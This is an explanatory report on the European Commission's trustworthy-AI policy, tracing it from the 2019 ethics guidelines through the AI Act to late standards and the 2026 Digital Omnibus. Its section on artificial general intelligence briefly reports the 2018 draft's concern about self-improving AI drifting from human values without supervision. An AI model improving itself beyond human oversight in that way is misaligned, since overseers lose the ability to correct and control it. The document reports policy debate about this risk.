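# The European Commission's trustworthy-AI strategy: from ethics guidelines to product-safety law

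## Trust as a policy goal and the ethics guidelines, 2018 to 2019

The trustworthy-AI strategy has been the European Commission's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018. Its central idea is that people and companies will adopt AI more readily if rules give them reason to trust it. The Commission is the executive of the European Union (EU). It proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the governments of the member states then amend and adopt, and it enforces some of them itself. The strategy began with voluntary ethics guidelines, which a group of experts wrote for the Commission in 2018 and 2019. The Commission then proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

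### The reasoning in four links

A theory of change is the chain of causes by which an organisation expects its actions to produce the result it wants. The European Commission's theory of change for AI is spread across three of its policy papers. *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) set out the original strategy, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) accompanied the ethics guidelines, and the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) opened the consultation on legislation.

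All three reflect an economic worry. In its 2018 strategy, the European Commission estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The Commission wanted European industry to adopt AI quickly and saw public reluctance as one of the obstacles.

1. Rules create trust. In 2018 the European Commission argued that a high level of safety, together with efficient redress for victims, helps to build "user trust and social acceptance". On this view people accept a system because the law holds its maker to a standard and because someone will compensate them if it fails.

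2. Trust brings adoption. In 2019 the European Commission warned that applying AI unreflectively would lead to "reluctance by citizens to accept or use it". A year later the European Commission joined links 1 and 2 in a single sentence of the White Paper: a clear regulatory framework would make consumers and businesses trust AI "and therefore speed up the uptake of the technology".

3. One rulebook keeps the single market whole. The single market is the area in which goods and services move freely between member states, and a different AI law in each of them would break it up. The European Commission argued in 2018 that joint legal solutions would prevent this and so help start-ups to emerge. By 2020 the European Commission could point to countries going their own way: a German advisory commission had called for a five-level system of regulation, Denmark had a prototype "Data Ethics Seal",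 and Malta had a voluntary certification scheme.

4. A large market's rules spread abroad, a process often known as the Brussels effect. In 2018 the European Commission wrote that the EU's existing legal framework "can set the global standard". In 2019 the European Commission wrote that it "will".

Some of the links can hold even if others fail. Link 3 would save companies money even if citizens never trusted AI more, since a firm that sells in twenty countries would have one set of rules to follow instead of twenty. Link 1 covers two audiences. In the White Paper, the European Commission described citizens who fear being left powerless against algorithmic decisions, and companies that worry about legal uncertainty. It offered companies predictability, which a clear law can provide without any change in public opinion. Reassuring citizens is harder, because they have to notice the law and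 believe that it works.

### The expert group and its guidelines

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 members to a new High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members came from 28 countries and included philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, companies, consumer organisations and trade unions. They had nine months for the work. Under their rules of procedure, they normally adopted texts by consensus, but any member could publish a dissent instead of signing. No member did, although the guidelines state on their first page that not every member agrees with every statement in them.

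The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December 2018 and opened it to public comment for six weeks, receiving 511 responses. The final text came out on 8 April 2019, and the Commission endorsed its main requirements the same day. The table compares the draft with the final text, as Smuha and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describe it.

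| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components of trustworthy AI | Ethical purpose (including respect for the law); technical robustness | Lawful; ethical; robust |
| Principles | Beneficence; non-maleficence; autonomy; justice; explicability | Respect for human autonomy; prevention of harm; fairness; explicability |
| Requirements | Ten | Seven: human agency and oversight; systems that work reliably and resist attack; respect for privacy and sound handling of data; transparency; fair treatment of different groups of people; benefit to society and the environment; accountability |
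| Practical tool | Assessment list | Assessment list, with a trial period |

Some of these changes were substantive. Many commenters complained that the draft blurred the line between ethics and law, so the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had a small legal task force separate the two, and "lawful" became a component of its own. The group also dropped the principle of beneficence, the duty to do good with AI, which Smuha lists among the points the members fought over most. Commenters also found the draft's ambition of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow. They wanted the framework to cover every system used in Europe, wherever its maker is based, and Smuha compares this to the reach of the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This is an early form of link 4, though the draft had said that Europe could only broadcast its ethical approach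 if it was competitive at global level.

The four principles are too general for an engineer to apply directly, so the requirements and the assessment list make them more specific. For example, the principle of respect for human autonomy corresponds to the requirement of human agency and oversight, for which the European Commission distinguished three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which in many cases is neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, people intervene during design and then monitor the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's whole activity, including its social effects, and decides whether and when to use it, and when to override it.

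A company that builds software for sorting job applications would therefore have to work out who sees the rankings, whether that person can reverse one, and who may switch the tool off. The less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing it needs. The amount of oversight needed also depends on the stakes. In the Commission's illustration, a system that suggests an unsuitable book needs less supervision than one that might misdiagnose a cancer. But developers fill in the assessment list themselves, and the guidelines don't legally oblige them to complete it or act on the answers.

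The Commission uses "human-centric AI" to mean AI that serves people and respects their fundamental rights, with human well-being as its ultimate aim. The guidelines use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, observes that nearly everyone agrees AI should be trustworthy, but that it is much less clear what the word involves. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans, not machines, can be trustworthy. He wrote this in a newspaper article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces in part. Commenters on the draft guidelines had raised similar objections, which the group answered in the final text. As Smuha explains, the term there covers the people and organisations that build,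 deploy and use a system as well as the system itself.

That answer deals with the philosophical complaint reasonably well, but it leaves a practical difficulty for link 1. Trustworthiness is a quality of a product and its maker, while trust is a person's attitude, and one can exist without the other. People rely on shoddy products and refuse sound ones. A rule can act on the product directly, but it changes people's attitudes only if they learn about the rule and think someone enforces it.

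### The dispute over artificial general intelligence

The experts could not agree whether guidelines for practitioners should mention artificial general intelligence, a machine able to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. No such system existed in 2018. Smuha calls this the "most blatant example" of conflicting views in the public consultation, and says the comments mirrored a split within the group. The members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserve assessment, but they disagreed over whether general AI, or machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, counted as such a risk.

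By December 2018, one side had got a subsection on longer-term concerns into the official consultation draft, under a notice that its contents were highly controversial. In it, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence argued that the probability of such scenarios might look very low, but the damage could in some instances be very high, so it was worth spending resources on reducing the uncertainty. It gave three examples: artificial consciousness, which might create suffering on a large scale; artificial moral agents, which could undermine human responsibility; and general AI that improves itself by building ever more powerful successors without supervision. A footnote explained that such a system might drift away from human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each round of self-improvement. This is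 recognisably the alignment problem as researchers on advanced AI describe it.

The final text says much less on the subject. It keeps a short passage on longer-term concerns but does not say whether general AI is one of them. The critical concerns that Smuha picks out from it are more immediate: AI systems that hide the fact that they are machines, the tracking of individuals, and lethal autonomous weapons. Metzinger said that the substance on long-term risks had been "destroyed", a judgment the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) quotes with approval on his blog.

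The consensus rule probably explains this better than the influence of the companies in the group. Smuha reports that disagreements over general AI often did not follow stakeholder lines. A text that 52 people must accept will say little about a scenario that many of them consider fanciful.

### Ethics washing and the missing red lines

Metzinger's larger charge was "ethics washing", the use of voluntary ethical principles to avoid binding regulation. He wrote that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time", distracting the public and delaying effective law. Haggstrom, who had worked with him on passages left out of the final text, agreed. Neither man rejected the guidelines outright. Metzinger called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document in the world on the subject.

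The charge had force because the guidelines contain no "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody may pursue whatever the benefits. Even in the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence listed only "critical concerns", admitted that its members disagreed about how serious they were, and said that it might shorten the list. The closest the final text comes to a prohibition is its statement that work on a system "should not proceed in that form" if developers can find no ethically acceptable balance between competing principles. But the guidelines are voluntary, and developers make that judgement on their own.

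Smuha replies that the critics confuse ethics with law. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and expert groups have no power to make anything else. Plenty of EU law already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new legislation. In their June 2019 policy recommendations, the same 52 experts also urged the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. In her account, ethics and law are both necessary, and neither can replace the other. This reading fits the Commission's 2018 strategy, which described self-regulation as a "first set of benchmarks" and left it to public authorities to bring the legal framework into line with fundamental rights.

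Smuha and Metzinger both had a stake, since Smuha had run the process and Metzinger had lost arguments in it. Later events favour Smuha on the main point. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis on European AI regulation, finds that the expert group's work influenced the AI Act. The guidelines therefore did not replace binding law, though it is harder to say whether they delayed it. Gornet also lends some support to Metzinger's suspicion about motives, concluding from an analysis of 436 AI ethics charters from many kinds of organisation that the organisations use them as a means of communication and influence.

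### The evidence for links 1 and 2

The Commission presented links 1 and 2 as common sense and cited no study in any of the passages where it stated them. Its White Paper called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside a lack of investment and skills, but gave no source and did not estimate how much each of the three contributes.

In its 2018 strategy, the European Commission reported that 25% of large EU companies had used big data analytics in 2017, against 10% of small and medium-sized ones. Analytics is only a rough stand-in for AI, but general distrust cannot easily explain this gap, because large and small firms operate under the same laws and sell to the same public. Differences in money and skills can explain it, since only one in five smaller firms was highly digitised and a third of the workforce lacked basic digital skills. A defender of link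 2 might answer that legal uncertainty is a greater burden for a firm without a legal department, which is plausible, though the figures cannot confirm it.

Manufacturing is an even more awkward case. The European Commission noted that over half of Europe's top manufacturers already used AI somewhere in their operations, compared with 30% in Japan and 28% in the United States. Europe held that lead before it had any general law on AI. Perhaps manufacturers depend little on public trust because they install AI in their own plants. Or perhaps Europe's long-standing machine safety law had already produced the effect attributed to rules in link 1. The comparison between three regions shows only a correlation, which is compatible with both explanations.

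Outside supporters argued in much the same way. In its response to the White Paper, *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the research organisation GovAI pointed to evidence that most Europeans wanted AI to be carefully managed. This shows a demand for rules, but not that rules would make people trust AI more, let alone use it. GovAI also argued that accidents and misuse could destroy the trust that the industry needs. This argument is stronger because it includes a mechanism. If so, rules would work mainly by preventing scandals, and their success would be hard to see because nobody can observe a loss of trust that never happened.

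Surveys alone could not show whether these links hold. If people who trust AI also use it more, trust may have led them to use it, but regular use may also have made them trust it, or a third factor such as education may explain both. To test link 1 convincingly, researchers would show the same AI system to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one that a regulator had approved it, and compare their trust. To test link 2, they would then have to track what people did, because people can say they trust a product without using it. A rise in the share of companies using AI after the AI Act would not prove much by itself either, because the technology became far more capable over the same years.

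The Commission ran one large trial in this period, testing the assessment list with more than 350 organisations from June to December 2019. They reported on whether the list was workable, which does not directly show whether customers or citizens trusted the resulting systems more. The trial's most useful result was the Commission's conclusion that existing law already reflected a number of the seven requirements but, in many sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

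## From guidelines to a product-safety law, 2020 to 2021

When von der Leyen pledged in 2019 to legislate on AI, she called for "a coordinated European approach on the human and ethical implications" of the technology (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). She and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had also called for a "GDPR for AI" (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*). The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020, within her first 100 days, and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act bore little resemblance to the GDPR, which gives people rights over their personal data. It mostly sets requirements that companies must meet before they sell a product, much as EU law does for toys and lifts.

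### The case for binding rules

The White Paper set out two goals, an "ecosystem of excellence" that would bring research and investment and an "ecosystem of trust" that would come from regulation. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, explains why voluntary principles could not create the ecosystem of trust. People harmed by a system cannot enforce such principles, and no outside body checks whether companies respect them. Customers would also have to work out which of many competing codes applied to which product.

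The European Commission offered two cases as evidence that distrust reduces sales. In March 2020 a market research firm predicted that the facial recognition market would grow by 14.5% a year. Three months later, after claims that the technology was discriminatory, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. In the second case, hospitals were slow to adopt AI that diagnoses Covid-19 from scans because they were reluctant to use uncertified technology. The first case shows that a scandal can shrink a market, but not that regulation would have prevented the scandal. The second is better evidence because the hospitals were waiting for the kind of assurance that a law could provide, but they are professional buyers, so their caution is little evidence of how the general public would behave.

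More than 1,200 organisations and individuals responded to the consultation on the White Paper. Among small and medium-sized companies, 40% wanted new legislation, 37% saw gaps in existing law and only 16% thought existing law sufficient. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these figures do not represent European business as a whole, but they show that campaigners were not the only ones who wanted rules.

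Respondents agreed less about how far the rules should reach. While 42.5% wanted to limit new requirements to high-risk AI, 30.6% had doubts about doing so, and more civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it. Of six possible requirements, respondents rated clear rules on liability and safety highest, with 72% calling them very important, compared with 63% for human oversight. The Commission nevertheless left liability to a separate law.

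### Five options and a disputed price

The European Commission compared five ways of regulating AI and estimated what each would cost companies by 2025.

| Option | Cost of meeting the requirements | Cost of verification | Commission's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | €0–3 billion, all voluntary | None | Uncertain take-up; countries would still pass their own laws |
| 2. Separate rules for each sector | No estimate | No estimate | Risk of gaps and inconsistent definitions |
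| 3. One law for high-risk AI | €100–500 million | About €100 million | Effective at a proportionate cost |
| 3+. Option 3 with voluntary codes for other AI | €100–500 million, and up to €3 billion with voluntary spending | Slightly above €100 million | Chosen |
| 4. One law for all AI | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion | Burdens many systems that do not depend on public trust |

The low estimate for option 3 depends on several assumptions. The Commission put the average cost of developing an AI system at €170,000. It estimated the extra cost of compliance at €6,000–7,000, after deducting the cost of what careful companies do anyway, and treated this as roughly 4–5% of investment. Applying that percentage to a high forecast of €65 billion for AI investment in the EU in 2025 gives about €3 billion, the figure for option 4. The Commission then assumed, without measuring the share, that only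 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk, because the law would reserve the label for exceptional cases. This reduces the total to €100–500 million.

Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated a far higher cost, up to €400,000 for a small company with one high-risk product. Most of the difference comes from the quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control its own work, which the Act requires of every maker of high-risk AI. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute whose study Mueller had drawn on, called his estimate too high but put the cost of setting up such a system from scratch at €193,000–330,000. Commission staff had left this cost out. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they said that most AI companies already had such a system and that including it would be "misleading".

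The staff's assumption was plausible for established firms. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that about 36,000 IT companies worldwide hold a certificate under the best-known quality management standard. But the impact assessment defends the assumption only for makers of products that already need an outside check and for sellers of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. A start-up selling recruitment software belongs to neither group. By the Commission's figures, the average small or medium-sized company adds €174,000 of value a year, which is less than the lowest CEPS estimate of the cost of a new quality management system. The official total may therefore be about right for the industry as a whole but still badly understate the cost to a newcomer.

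### Why the Commission chose product law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. But Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to harmonise national laws that would otherwise obstruct the single market, and the Commission argued that diverging national rules on AI would obstruct it. Only the limits on police use of live biometric identification rest on a different article, which concerns data protection. The single rulebook, link 3 in the Commission's reasoning, became the Act's legal foundation as well as an economic argument for it.

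Product law also offered procedures that companies already knew. In the mid-1980s, European legislators stopped trying to write detailed technical rules for every kind of product (Ho-Dac, 2023, *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*). They confined the law to essential requirements and left the details to technical standards. In 2008 they strengthened the checks on companies and called the result the New Legislative Framework. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the AI Act's wording to a decision from that year. A manufacturer of industrial machines could therefore add the AI requirements to an assessment it already carried out.

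The Commission's third reason was that the law would last. It could be general and leave the technical solutions to standards bodies, which can revise a standard without new legislation. The Commission also proposed a broad definition of AI and a power to add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within areas the law already named.

This approach has worked better for some technologies than for others. AI agents, systems that plan a task and carry it out with other software, became common only after the Commission had drafted the Act. The Act does not mention them, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. General-purpose models fit less well because product law starts from a product's intended purpose, so legislators had to write separate rules for them.

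### A CV-screening system, step by step

The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, which include software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. To draw up that list, the Commission considered, among other things, how severe and reversible the harm might be and whether people could opt out, which someone who needs a job can rarely do when an employer screens CVs.

The process begins with the essential requirements, which state goals. The company has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, give employers proper instructions, make human oversight possible and achieve adequate accuracy. The law requires representative training data, for example, but does not specify how many women's CVs that means. To test whether the software ranks an ethnic minority lower, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. Veale and Zuiderveen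 Borgesius point out that the draft Act gave makers of high-risk systems a limited exemption for bias testing.

Harmonised standards turn these goals into technical instructions. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write the standards at the Commission's request. The recruitment company would mainly consult those on bias and dataset quality. In 2021 the Commission assumed that a large set of standards would be ready within three to four years, but in 2025 it acknowledged that they were still missing.

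Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use its own methods instead, but must then show that they satisfy the law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider this costlier and riskier, and conclude that the real rule-making will happen in the standards bodies.

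The recruitment company then carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outsider has to approve the result. The company checks its quality management system, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the software after sale.

If a medical device such as a scanner already needs an outside check before sale, a notified body (an independent testing organisation accredited by a member state) examines the AI requirements together with the rest of the device. The European Commission estimated that reviewing the documents for one product would cost €3,000–7,500. For most other high-risk systems, including hiring tools that might discriminate, companies do the assessment themselves. The Commission defended this by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop.

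The recruitment company can now apply the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers, and sell its software in every member state. Because the software is not part of another product and mainly affects people's rights, the company must also register it in a public EU database.

Once the software is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can follow up complaints, inspect it, demand data and source code, impose fines and order the company to withdraw it. The company must report serious incidents, and it must repeat the assessment if it substantially changes the software in ways its documentation did not foresee. An employer that repurposes the software to choose staff for dismissal takes on the maker's duties.

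Nobody outside the company has checked the software before sale, so much depends on these authorities. Yet the European Commission expected the work to require only one to 25 full-time staff in each member state (*Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report*, 2021).

### From seven requirements to seven articles

The White Paper condensed the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines into five, covering data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The Act spells these out in Articles 9 to 15 and adds a duty to manage risks. It is a coincidence that there are seven of these articles and seven requirements in the guidelines.

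| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Articles of the AI Act | What the Act narrowed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (human oversight) | Oversight serves to reduce risks to health, safety and rights; there is no wider duty to support people's autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management); 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) | Largely kept |
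| Privacy and data governance | 10 (data and data governance) | Covers data quality; leaves privacy to the GDPR |
| Transparency | 11 (technical documentation); 12 (logs); 13 (information for users) | Serves authorities and business customers more than the people whom a system assesses |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | Addresses bias mainly through data; leaves accessibility and diversity to voluntary codes |
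| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Left to voluntary codes |
| Accountability | 9, 11 and 12 | Becomes mostly record-keeping; leaves redress to other laws |

The largest cut was to the scope, which the table does not show. The guidelines addressed everyone who builds or uses AI, but Articles 9 to 15 bind only the makers of high-risk systems. For most other AI, the proposal's only requirements were to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes.

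The European Commission dropped the requirement of societal and environmental well-being because it considered the idea too vague for a legal act and too difficult to put into practice. That criticism fits the guidelines' wording, but a narrower duty, such as reporting a system's energy use, would not have been vague.

Leaving out redress had more serious consequences for the strategy. Link 1 relied partly on compensation for victims, and the Commission conceded in its impact assessment that fully solving the problems it had identified would require both the Act and new liability rules. The EU has since revised its general product liability law, but the Commission withdrew its separate AI liability proposal in 2025.

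The proposal was stricter than the guidelines in one respect, because it banned certain manipulative systems, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected little from the bans on manipulation, which applied only where someone intended to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. One example the Commission gave was an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers drive for longer than is safe.

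### Can product law protect fundamental rights?

Fairness in hiring is harder to test than whether a lift can carry its rated load. If recruitment software shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, a standard can require the company to measure and record the gap, but it can hardly settle whether the gap is acceptable. Under EU equality law, that depends on whether the criterion behind the gap serves a legitimate aim and is necessary to achieve it, which courts judge case by case.

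According to Ho-Dac, no earlier law of this type had named fundamental rights among the interests it protects. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius object that the bodies now interpreting those rights are poorly suited to do so. Consumer groups lack the money and staff to follow technical committees, and most of the communities that AI affects have no experience of standardisation. The European Parliament cannot veto a standard. The two scholars also see a constitutional risk that judges might decide the Commission has unlawfully handed its rule-making power to private organisations.

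They concede that even ordinary safety standards involve value judgements, such as how much risk is tolerable, so lifts and hiring software differ only in degree on this point. The more important difference for trust is who benefits from certification. A lift's safety certificate directly benefits its passengers. Employers buy recruitment software, but applicants bear the consequences of its mistakes. A CE marking shows the employer that the maker considers the remaining risks acceptable, which gives a rejected applicant little reason to trust the decision.

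Defenders of the Act can reply that it was meant to work alongside other laws that protect rights. The GDPR still limits fully automated decisions about people, and equality law still forbids discrimination in hiring. The Act gives the authorities that enforce those laws records they previously lacked of how a system was built and how it performs. This is a good answer for public enforcement, but the records help individual applicants less, because the company does not have to show them its technical documentation. The Act may also prevent further protection. The Commission intended it to prevent diverging national rules for AI outside the high-risk category, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius fear that it will block legitimate national policies.

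The European Commission considered reserving product-style assessment for physical safety and regulating risks to rights mainly through the organisations that use AI. It rejected this because rights law already bound those organisations but often did not bind developers. The recruitment example supports the decision, because if the software learned a bias from its training data, the company that chose the data can correct it far more easily than an employer who sees only the rankings.

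The Commission also rejected a requirement for a separate assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights, arguing that most users would have to assess data protection risks anyway. Legislators partly reversed this in the Act adopted in 2024, which requires such an assessment from public bodies and some private companies, such as banks that score borrowers, but not from an ordinary private employer that screens CVs.

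Ho-Dac, a law professor who also volunteers on France's AI standards committee, argues that standards can and should deal with fundamental rights. In her view, the dangers of high-risk AI are largely dangers to rights, so a standard that ignored them would not meet the law's requirements. Standards could also explain rights to engineers who would never read a court judgment. She accepts the criticisms of the process and wants more groups to take part. On the constitutional point, she notes that the EU's Court of Justice already treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, which allows judges to review them, and that Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard.

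Her argument is convincing for procedural duties, such as testing for bias, recording the results and consulting the people affected. It is weaker where someone has to decide how much unequal treatment is too much. Wider participation would make such decisions more legitimate, but the early drafts showed little sign of it. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the standards on bias and dataset quality had not yet gone out for public comment and their contents were still confidential.

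## Late standards, postponed rules and the Brussels effect, 2022 to 2026

The Commission ordered the AI Act's technical standards about a year before legislators adopted the Act. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, the two private standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and also the August deadline that the Commission set in June 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research timeline that its staff updated that month. The others were still in development.

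### Why one standard is not enough

The finished standard, EN 18286, sets out how a maker of AI systems should organise its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission had published a reference to it in the Official Journal (both dates are from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Companies that followed the standard could not benefit from the presumption of conformity until then.

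A company that sells CV-screening software can now use EN 18286 to set up its procedures and paperwork, but it has no harmonised standard for testing whether the software treats ethnic groups differently. It has to devise those tests itself and defend them to the authorities.

The authorities also lack a common yardstick, so an inspector in Lisbon and another in Helsinki could reach different conclusions about the same product. In practice, there would then be no single rulebook, which is link 3 in the Commission's reasoning. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, that timely standards reduce the risk of "uneven application of the rules across Member States". The Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, when standards are missing, but these were also late, as were the national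 authorities that should supervise the market.

The Commission has little control over how quickly the standards are drafted. Private organisations draft them by consensus, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials observe the AI committee. They can explain the law to its members but may not vote or interfere in the technical content. The Commission's main power is to refuse to publish a reference to a finished standard, but a refusal would cause more delay.

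The experts also began work while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, so the Commission had to amend its request in 2025 to match the final text. Quality management was probably the easiest part to finish, because companies in many industries have run certified quality systems for decades, while nobody has comparable experience with standards on algorithmic bias.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee's drafting and that the public could see neither the minutes nor the experts' affiliations. In late August the European Commission told the group that it held no documents showing who the experts worked for. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, but asked it to make the process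 more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

The secrecy matters, even if it is lawful, because the strategy relies on rules to create trust. A rejected job applicant could not find out who had decided how to test recruitment software for bias.

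### Competitiveness and the Digital Omnibus on AI

While the standards were delayed, EU politicians grew more worried about competitiveness. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission arguing that regulation was one of the things holding back European technology companies. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025.

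Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026). The Council, made up of the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment would have started to apply.

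| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | The Act's requirements apply directly | The Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
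| Safety components | Broad definition with unclear limits | Only AI intended to prevent or reduce danger to people or property |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Sensitive personal data for bias testing | Makers of high-risk systems may use it in exceptional cases | Companies that use those systems, and makers and users of other AI, may do so too |
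| Sexual imagery | No specific ban | Ban on AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |

In the law's preamble, legislators blamed delays to standards and national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Those delays explain the new dates, but not the softer duty on staff knowledge or the narrower definition of a safety component, neither of which addresses a lack of standards. Legislators justified the softer duty partly by the burden on smaller companies, so cost and competitiveness seem to have shaped the law as well. Yet the law was not simply deregulation, since it also contained the new ban and gave the Commission the power to supervise AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

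Product law had appealed to the Commission partly because it would fit in with manufacturers' existing checks. But legislators later found that the AI Act and the machinery regulation might overlap, so they moved the AI requirements for machines into the machinery regulation. The level of protection should stay consistent with the Act, and manufacturers may use standards written for the Act until machinery has its own.

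For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission may limit particular requirements of the Act where the product's own law gives equivalent protection. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents this power as a way to resolve overlaps, and it may well save manufacturers duplicate work. But it brings the system closer to separate rules for each sector, an option the Commission rejected in 2021.

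Critics objected to the Omnibus for opposite reasons. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She had previously argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she thinks the EU has only given itself more time. European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society organisations, and other campaigners objected that the package weakened protection people had already been promised.

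Both complaints can be true. Raposo is right that waiting does not make the requirements lighter, because the CV-screening company will face essentially the same ones in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. The delay also leaves job applicants without the protection of those requirements for another sixteen months.

For some applicants the wait could be much longer. Under the Act's grace period, which the Omnibus clarifies, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design. This spares companies from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and to put off significant redesigns, even ones that would make a system fairer.

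The postponement also put companies that had prepared for August 2026 at a disadvantage. The White Paper had offered businesses predictability, but these companies received legal certainty about the delay only days in advance, after spending money that slower competitors could still save. Some of the supporting material remains unfinished. In November 2026 the Commission was consulting on a template for the fundamental rights assessments due from December 2027 (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

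### When companies export European rules

The European Commission's *AI Act* page still says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". EU lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly, according to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, which itself expected the effect to be limited.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the theory of the Brussels effect to explain why companies often follow EU rules where no law obliges them to. A multinational selling in Europe must build a compliant product. It can then sell that product everywhere or keep a second version for the rest of the world. Suppose maintaining a second version of a program would cost €2 million a year, while selling the European version elsewhere would cost €1.5 million in extra paperwork and lost performance. The company will sell one version, and European rules will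 protect customers in Brazil or Texas. If engineers can switch off the European features abroad at almost no cost, the company will keep two versions.

Siegmann and Anderljung built on Bradford's work in 2022 to forecast what the AI Act would do. In their account, a de facto effect is more likely under these conditions:

- The EU market is so large that foreign companies would rather comply than leave.
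- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise they would change nothing abroad.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the means to enforce them.
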